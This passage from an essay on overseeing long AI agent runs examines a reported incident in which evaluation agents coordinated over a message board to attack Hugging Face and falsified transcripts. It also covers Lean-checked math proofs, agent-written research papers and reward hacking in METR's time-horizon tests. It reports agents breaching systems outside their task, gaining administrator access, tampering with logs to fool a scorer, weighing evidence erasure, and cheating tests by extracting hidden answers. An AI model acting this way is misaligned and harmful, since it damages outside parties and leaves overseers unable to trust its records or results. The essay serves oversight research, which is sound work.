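A large incident is therefore much easier to notice than a few isolated bad runs, and it gets easier to trace once someone has understood one case. Once investigators knew about the message board, a text search found nearly all the agents that had used it. Reviewers can therefore group flags that mention the same unusual file or address and investigate each group as one incident.

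Companies could also start by reviewing the runs most likely to be bad. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If bad runs were concentrated to the same degree, reviewing only runs on the unsolved tasks would cut the 1,500 false flags to about 330 and lose 7% of the true flags. Before the runs began, the company would have to know which tasks were unsolved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board.

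A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call team decided not to stop the evaluation. On July 5, after the agents' activity had overloaded the service behind the board, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline and restarted its cyber evaluations two days later. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the communication between agents.

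These alerts came from network and server monitoring tools, not from anyone reading transcripts. So did the July 19 alert that finally led OpenAI to its own agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it never warned the people running the evaluation. That is fair for July, but in June an alert did reach staff, who misjudged it.

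### Coordination across transcripts

OpenAI says it intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. A reviewer who assumed this isolation had worked might have treated each transcript as a separate case, as a rater treats separate answers.

This would still have revealed much of the misconduct. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the model it uses to review risky actions for its customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but OpenAI did not use that review during the evaluation.

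Single transcripts showed much less about how the agents organised themselves. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted the work often passed parts of it on. The researchers traced assignments back from 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Someone reading one of those nine transcripts might see a request from another agent without learning which agent had started the project.

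The researchers themselves misunderstood the coordinator's role while their data were incomplete. They thought its name, which began with "PHASEONE", referred to a stage in a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

Another agent agreed to run a test for the group, knowing that the test might crash its own machine. Its transcript ends just after the test. Messages on the board show the other agents waiting for its report, then concluding that the crash was permanent and warning everyone not to repeat the test. A reviewer with only that transcript would see the agent accept the risk, but not what the group learned from the test.

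Because the agents coordinated, the rate of misbehaviour could also change within hours. Among 533 agents that had been on the board since before the attack, the share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% on July 11, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A random audit the day before would have badly underestimated the problem. Sampling works well when runs are independent, but these runs were not, because the agents were reading the same messages.

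Comparing transcripts also clarified the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the test's answers but expected the scorer to reject any obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed. Early reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI's report still describes them as looking for solutions online.

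The evidence for this account is good but not conclusive. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

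The case partly supports both sides of the debate about Shlegeris's argument. Spending more time on individual transcripts would have exposed the misconduct, as he would expect, but explaining the joint projects required combining transcripts and messages. The incident is weaker evidence about agents that divide the work so that no single run contains an obvious violation, because these agents made little effort to do that and many plainly described what they were doing.

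None of the agents warned a person. The sweep for this behaviour found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Agents sometimes restrained themselves or each other. One refused to join what it called "malicious activity", and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But they raised such concerns only on the message board, if at all. A developer could test whether agents report more often when they have an obvious channel for it.

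### Transcripts that agents had altered

The researchers couldn't be sure that the record was genuine, a problem that people grading an answer don't have. At least 96 transcripts, a little over 7%, contained clear evidence that an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. In one, a command that should have printed one word appears to have printed another.

All the falsifications the researchers found were small and easy to recognise, because the agents were only testing whether the method worked. The agents' reasoning shows that they hoped to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. They rarely mentioned deceiving people, but a method that would fool an automated reader could also fool a human.

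The true number is probably higher than 96, since the sweep missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. If it found 60% of the altered transcripts, the total would be 160. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsification altogether, and the researchers discovered it only on the third visit.

Estimates like this assume that the missed cases resemble the ones found, but a perfect falsification would leave nothing to find. Wijk and colleagues answer that the crude tests they saw are far from tampering that leaves no trace. They would expect to see attempts of intermediate quality if agents had progressed from one to the other, but they found none. This argument is reasonable if agents improve gradually and keep their early attempts on the record, as these agents did.

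It also helped the researchers that the agents' preparations for the falsification remained visible in the transcripts, and that the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, where they often wrote down what they were testing. Reviewers can't count on either in future.

OpenAI and the researchers seem to disagree about how far the tampering went. In its report, OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the researchers found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors read a different record from these transcripts, or if OpenAI hadn't observed these cases. Which explanation is right matters because a monitor that reads altered transcripts can be misled in the same way as the scorer the agents imagined.

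Other parts of the record were lost by accident when the agents' machines reset, which erased recent activity from the transcript and from the agent's own memory. One agent found messages it didn't remember sending. The researchers estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some agents considered triggering a reset to erase evidence, but the researchers found no sign that any had succeeded by July 13.

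Comparing the transcripts with a second record would expose many alterations and gaps, provided the agents couldn't change that record too. The message board didn't fully meet this condition. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, and OpenAI copied the board for the researchers on July 20. The researchers think it unlikely that agents changed the board much, but they can't rule it out. A log on a separate system that agents can't reach would be safer.

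### Analysts that shared a model with the attackers

GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, but agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. In the larger set from the third visit, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts came from Sol.

Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked another analyst to review the case, which said the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

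A second opinion therefore moved the account further from the truth, which is a risk whenever reviewers share the same weaknesses.

The researchers didn't catch an analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents helping each other might make an analyst more inclined to do the same. Sympathy, poor judgement and deliberate deception could all produce the same lenient summary.

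Leniency by the analysts could hardly change the number of transcripts that mention the message board, because that number comes from a text search. But the finding that agents rarely tried to evade human detection depends almost entirely on the analysts' judgement, and a lenient analyst would err toward a reassuring finding like this one.

Future investigators could measure this problem by planting transcripts with known misconduct in the collection and counting how many the analysts report. They could also repeat the most important sweeps with a model from another developer and read the cases where the two models disagree. Neither test would require anyone to read the whole collection.

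### OpenAI's terms

A few weeks before the report came out, METR described the access that outside investigators need after a serious incident. The table compares METR's requests, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the access the researchers received.

| What METR asked for | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
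| Complete transcripts or environments | Nearly complete transcripts for July 7 to 13, and only one from before July 6 |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None |

OpenAI also set the dates and agreed on the seven questions the researchers would answer. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed the researchers to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning directly. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it.

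Some readers objected that this can't be called an independent investigation, since OpenAI controls whether the same people get access next time. The researchers took no payment apart from the free credits, and they stand by their conclusions. But they acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

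The narrow date range is a serious limitation. The one transcript from before July 6 shows an agent discovering a message board that others were already using, so the coordination began before the period the researchers could study. However, OpenAI invited them back twice after they reported gaps in the data, and the fuller data from the last visit revealed the falsified transcripts.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also leaves out the agents' prompt. The outside researchers say the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness. A permissive prompt is therefore an unlikely explanation, but readers can't check the wording.

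### Events outside the researchers' dates

The most serious breach of OpenAI's own systems came after July 13. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Another group rediscovered the message board and adopted the message-signing scheme that earlier agents had invented to stop impersonation.

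Agents can therefore build on each other's work without running at the same time. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, and agents had a new one within two days. Reviewers need to inspect shared storage as well as transcripts, because ending a run doesn't remove what the agent left there.

OpenAI has also re-examined millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted incidents would have missed this change. OpenAI used lessons from the attack to improve these reviews, so they are better evidence about similar behaviour than about forms of coordination nobody has seen yet.

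## When checking the finished product is enough

Investigators needed transcripts of the Hugging Face attack because nothing the agents submitted would have revealed it. But a lot of agent work ends in a product that people can test directly, such as a program or a mathematical proof. If the test is good enough, nobody has to read the agent's steps, however many there were, and long trajectories should be no harder to oversee than single answers.

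This objection is most convincing in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

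### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant. An author uses its formal language to write definitions, a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, Lean's axioms or results it has already accepted.

Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The proof starts with two even numbers, a = x + x and b = y + y. The author has to supply a number that shows a + b is even, in this case x + y. The kernel then checks that

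a + b = (x + y) + (x + y)

using rules of arithmetic it has already accepted. How the author thought of x + y makes no difference. For a hard theorem, finding the right steps may take years of work or millions of tokens, and a model could even have guessed them or copied them from somewhere, but the proof would be equally valid. Nobody needs the trajectory to know that the theorem is true.

Most ways of cheating are easy to catch. An author can leave a gap marked with the word *sorry*, or add an axiom that assumes what the proof should show. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, including such gaps. The kernel could have a bug, but people can run the same proof through an independently written checker. The timeline on Lean's website includes the 2026 launch of a public benchmark for these checkers.

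### What people still have to check

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalises it but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Every even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), and both terms are odd, so the proof takes one line. The kernel would accept it, because it is a correct proof of a different, trivial statement.

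Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. This usually takes far less time than reading the proof, especially if the definitions come from Lean's shared library, which many people have already used. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) makes a similar point about ten results that OpenAI published in August, all with Lean proofs. A machine can re-check the proofs, but someone still has to ask whether they answer the question that matters.

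That is harder if no person wrote the question. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had generated some of the questions in the October release, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond to *Scientific American*'s inquiry about this. If the mathematicians are right, reviewers have no earlier human version to compare with the formal statement.

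People also have to check that the Lean code matches the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and released a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They found places where the paper claims more than the Lean code proves, including an estimate in one of the paper's lemmas (intermediate results). They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

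The problem is probably not fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but anyone who wants to reuse the lemma, or learn from the paper why the theorem is true, still has to check the written argument.

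### Results without a Lean proof

About 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean proof, according to Infobae. If each family has one main result, that makes about 156 with a Lean proof and 216 without. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

Errors turned up within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. A faithful Lean version of the first manuscript would have exposed the wrong sign before publication, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the step that relied on it.

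Experts have to check any result that lacks a Lean proof. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote of its attempts at ten research problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". If an expert needed one 40-hour week to review each of the 216 results, reviewing them all would take 8,640 hours, or more than four working years.

Experts also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter more when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model produces 400 correct proofs and 3,600 wrong ones, and reviewers approve 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. They will approve 380 correct and 180 wrong, so almost a third of the approved proofs will be wrong. OpenAI's real figures may be much better, since a model can give up instead of offering a false proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed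 to solve, which would help outsiders judge how selective the release was.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Independent checking so far seems to consist of specialists looking at results in their own fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). No outside group seems to have published a systematic check of the collection by late November. The independent advisory panel that OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

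Buzzard's search for relevant results also shows a limit of Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. A Lean check is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but not for someone deciding whether it advances mathematics.

### Research questions with no test to pass

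In many fields, most of the work is deciding whether a result is worthwhile. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't yet public. One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that predicts from tables of data is losing accuracy because the data have changed.

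The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed each agent's paper as a conference referee would.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. The researchers had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers, but they didn't help with the experiments. Both papers would probably have passed an outcome check that covered only whether the code ran and reproduced the reported numbers.

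The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personality paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer called this "potentially circular", because the training could raise the score without giving the developer any real control over the trait. He also criticised the hand-picked traits and the small training datasets. In the other paper, the agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called that "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

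The reviewers found these faults by reading the papers, not the trajectories. This partly supports the objection, since an expert can reject bad work after seeing only the finished product. Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' logs to explain what had gone wrong. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents sent drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

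Accepting a paper would have required more than reading it. Suppose an agent tests 20 ideas that don't work, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If the agent reports only that success, its paper may look the same as one from an agent that tested a single idea. Someone has to read the trajectory to see the other 19 experiments. Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. They did find five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught all five.

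The study covered only two papers because these reviews required people who had spent months on the same question and who then spent "days on the review". Ordinary conference reviewing takes less effort but is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

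Two cases are also too few to show how often agents fail at such work, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both tasks a quarter of the time. They can't show whether the AI reviewers recognised quality either, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well on two bad papers. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar weaknesses, so the problem probably wasn't specific to one model or its software. They planned to test newer models.

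### Three time horizons for one model

Long software tasks seem to avoid these difficulties because they often come with automatic tests. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

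However, agents sometimes pass the tests by cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this happened in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. The true share could be higher, since METR can count only the cheating it detects.

METR (2026) explains that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it scored these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
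|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none reported |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, passes four by cheating and fails three. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If they are left out, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, which puts the horizon at 16 hours.

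METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Based on other evidence, METR believed the model wasn't significantly more capable than the best existing ones. OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

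METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. A submission copied from that code could be identical to an honest one, so a grader would have to look for evidence of cheating in the steps the model took to produce it.

This might not matter to someone who only needs that one program, provided it works. But METR wants to know whether the model could do similar work where there is no hidden answer to copy. A company deciding whether to trust an agent with its next project has the same question, so it also needs to know how the agent passed.

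In other cases, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. An agent that knows the tests can write a program that passes them and fails on everything else, which is a problem even for someone who only wants the program. Better tests would catch some of these programs, but someone first has to discover that the tests leaked, and they have little reason to check when a program gets a perfect score.

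### What an outcome check needs

Checking the finished product can replace reviewing the trajectory only if the checker is sound, the specification is complete and the agent does no harm outside the product.

A sound checker almost never accepts a product that fails the specification. Lean's kernel comes close because it checks every step of a proof, whereas software tests usually cover only a sample of inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so even a million tests would cover almost none of them. Testing a sample may be adequate for catching ordinary mistakes, which often show up on many inputs, but not for catching a program designed to pass the tests.

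The agent also must not be able to influence the checker. In multi-step reward hacking, for example, an agent can write trivial tests and then pass them. A checker that works for one model may fail for another that is more capable or more prone to cheating. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software, so tests that gave usable estimates for earlier models did not do so for Sol.

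A complete specification covers everything the user needs from the product. The formal statement of a theorem is complete if the user only wants to know whether the theorem is true. A program's specification might also have to cover security, speed and whether other people can maintain the code. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a detailed description of what their papers should deliver, but it couldn't define in advance what would count as a convincing answer. Where nobody can write such a definition, an expert has to judge the product, and sometimes the experiments behind it.

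The third condition concerns effects that inspecting the product can't reveal, such as the destruction of data in some solved runs. One agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository, and a referee who read only the paper wouldn't have known.

A valid Lean proof can leave a dispute about how it was produced unresolved. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. The proof is valid whether or not the allegation is true, so only records of what data the company and its models used could settle the dispute.

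A sandbox can prevent many outside effects. Developers still need to check that it worked, but this is usually much easier than reading the agent's reasoning. Sandboxes don't work for tasks meant to change something outside them, such as sending payments or managing a live server.

Meeting all three conditions also takes human work, but much of it comes before the runs. Suppose a team spends 400 hours writing a specification, building tests and securing a sandbox, and this saves three hours of review per run. After 134 runs, the team has saved more time than it spent. A company that runs the same kind of task thousands of times would save a lot of time, but for a single unusual project it would be better to have someone read the transcript.
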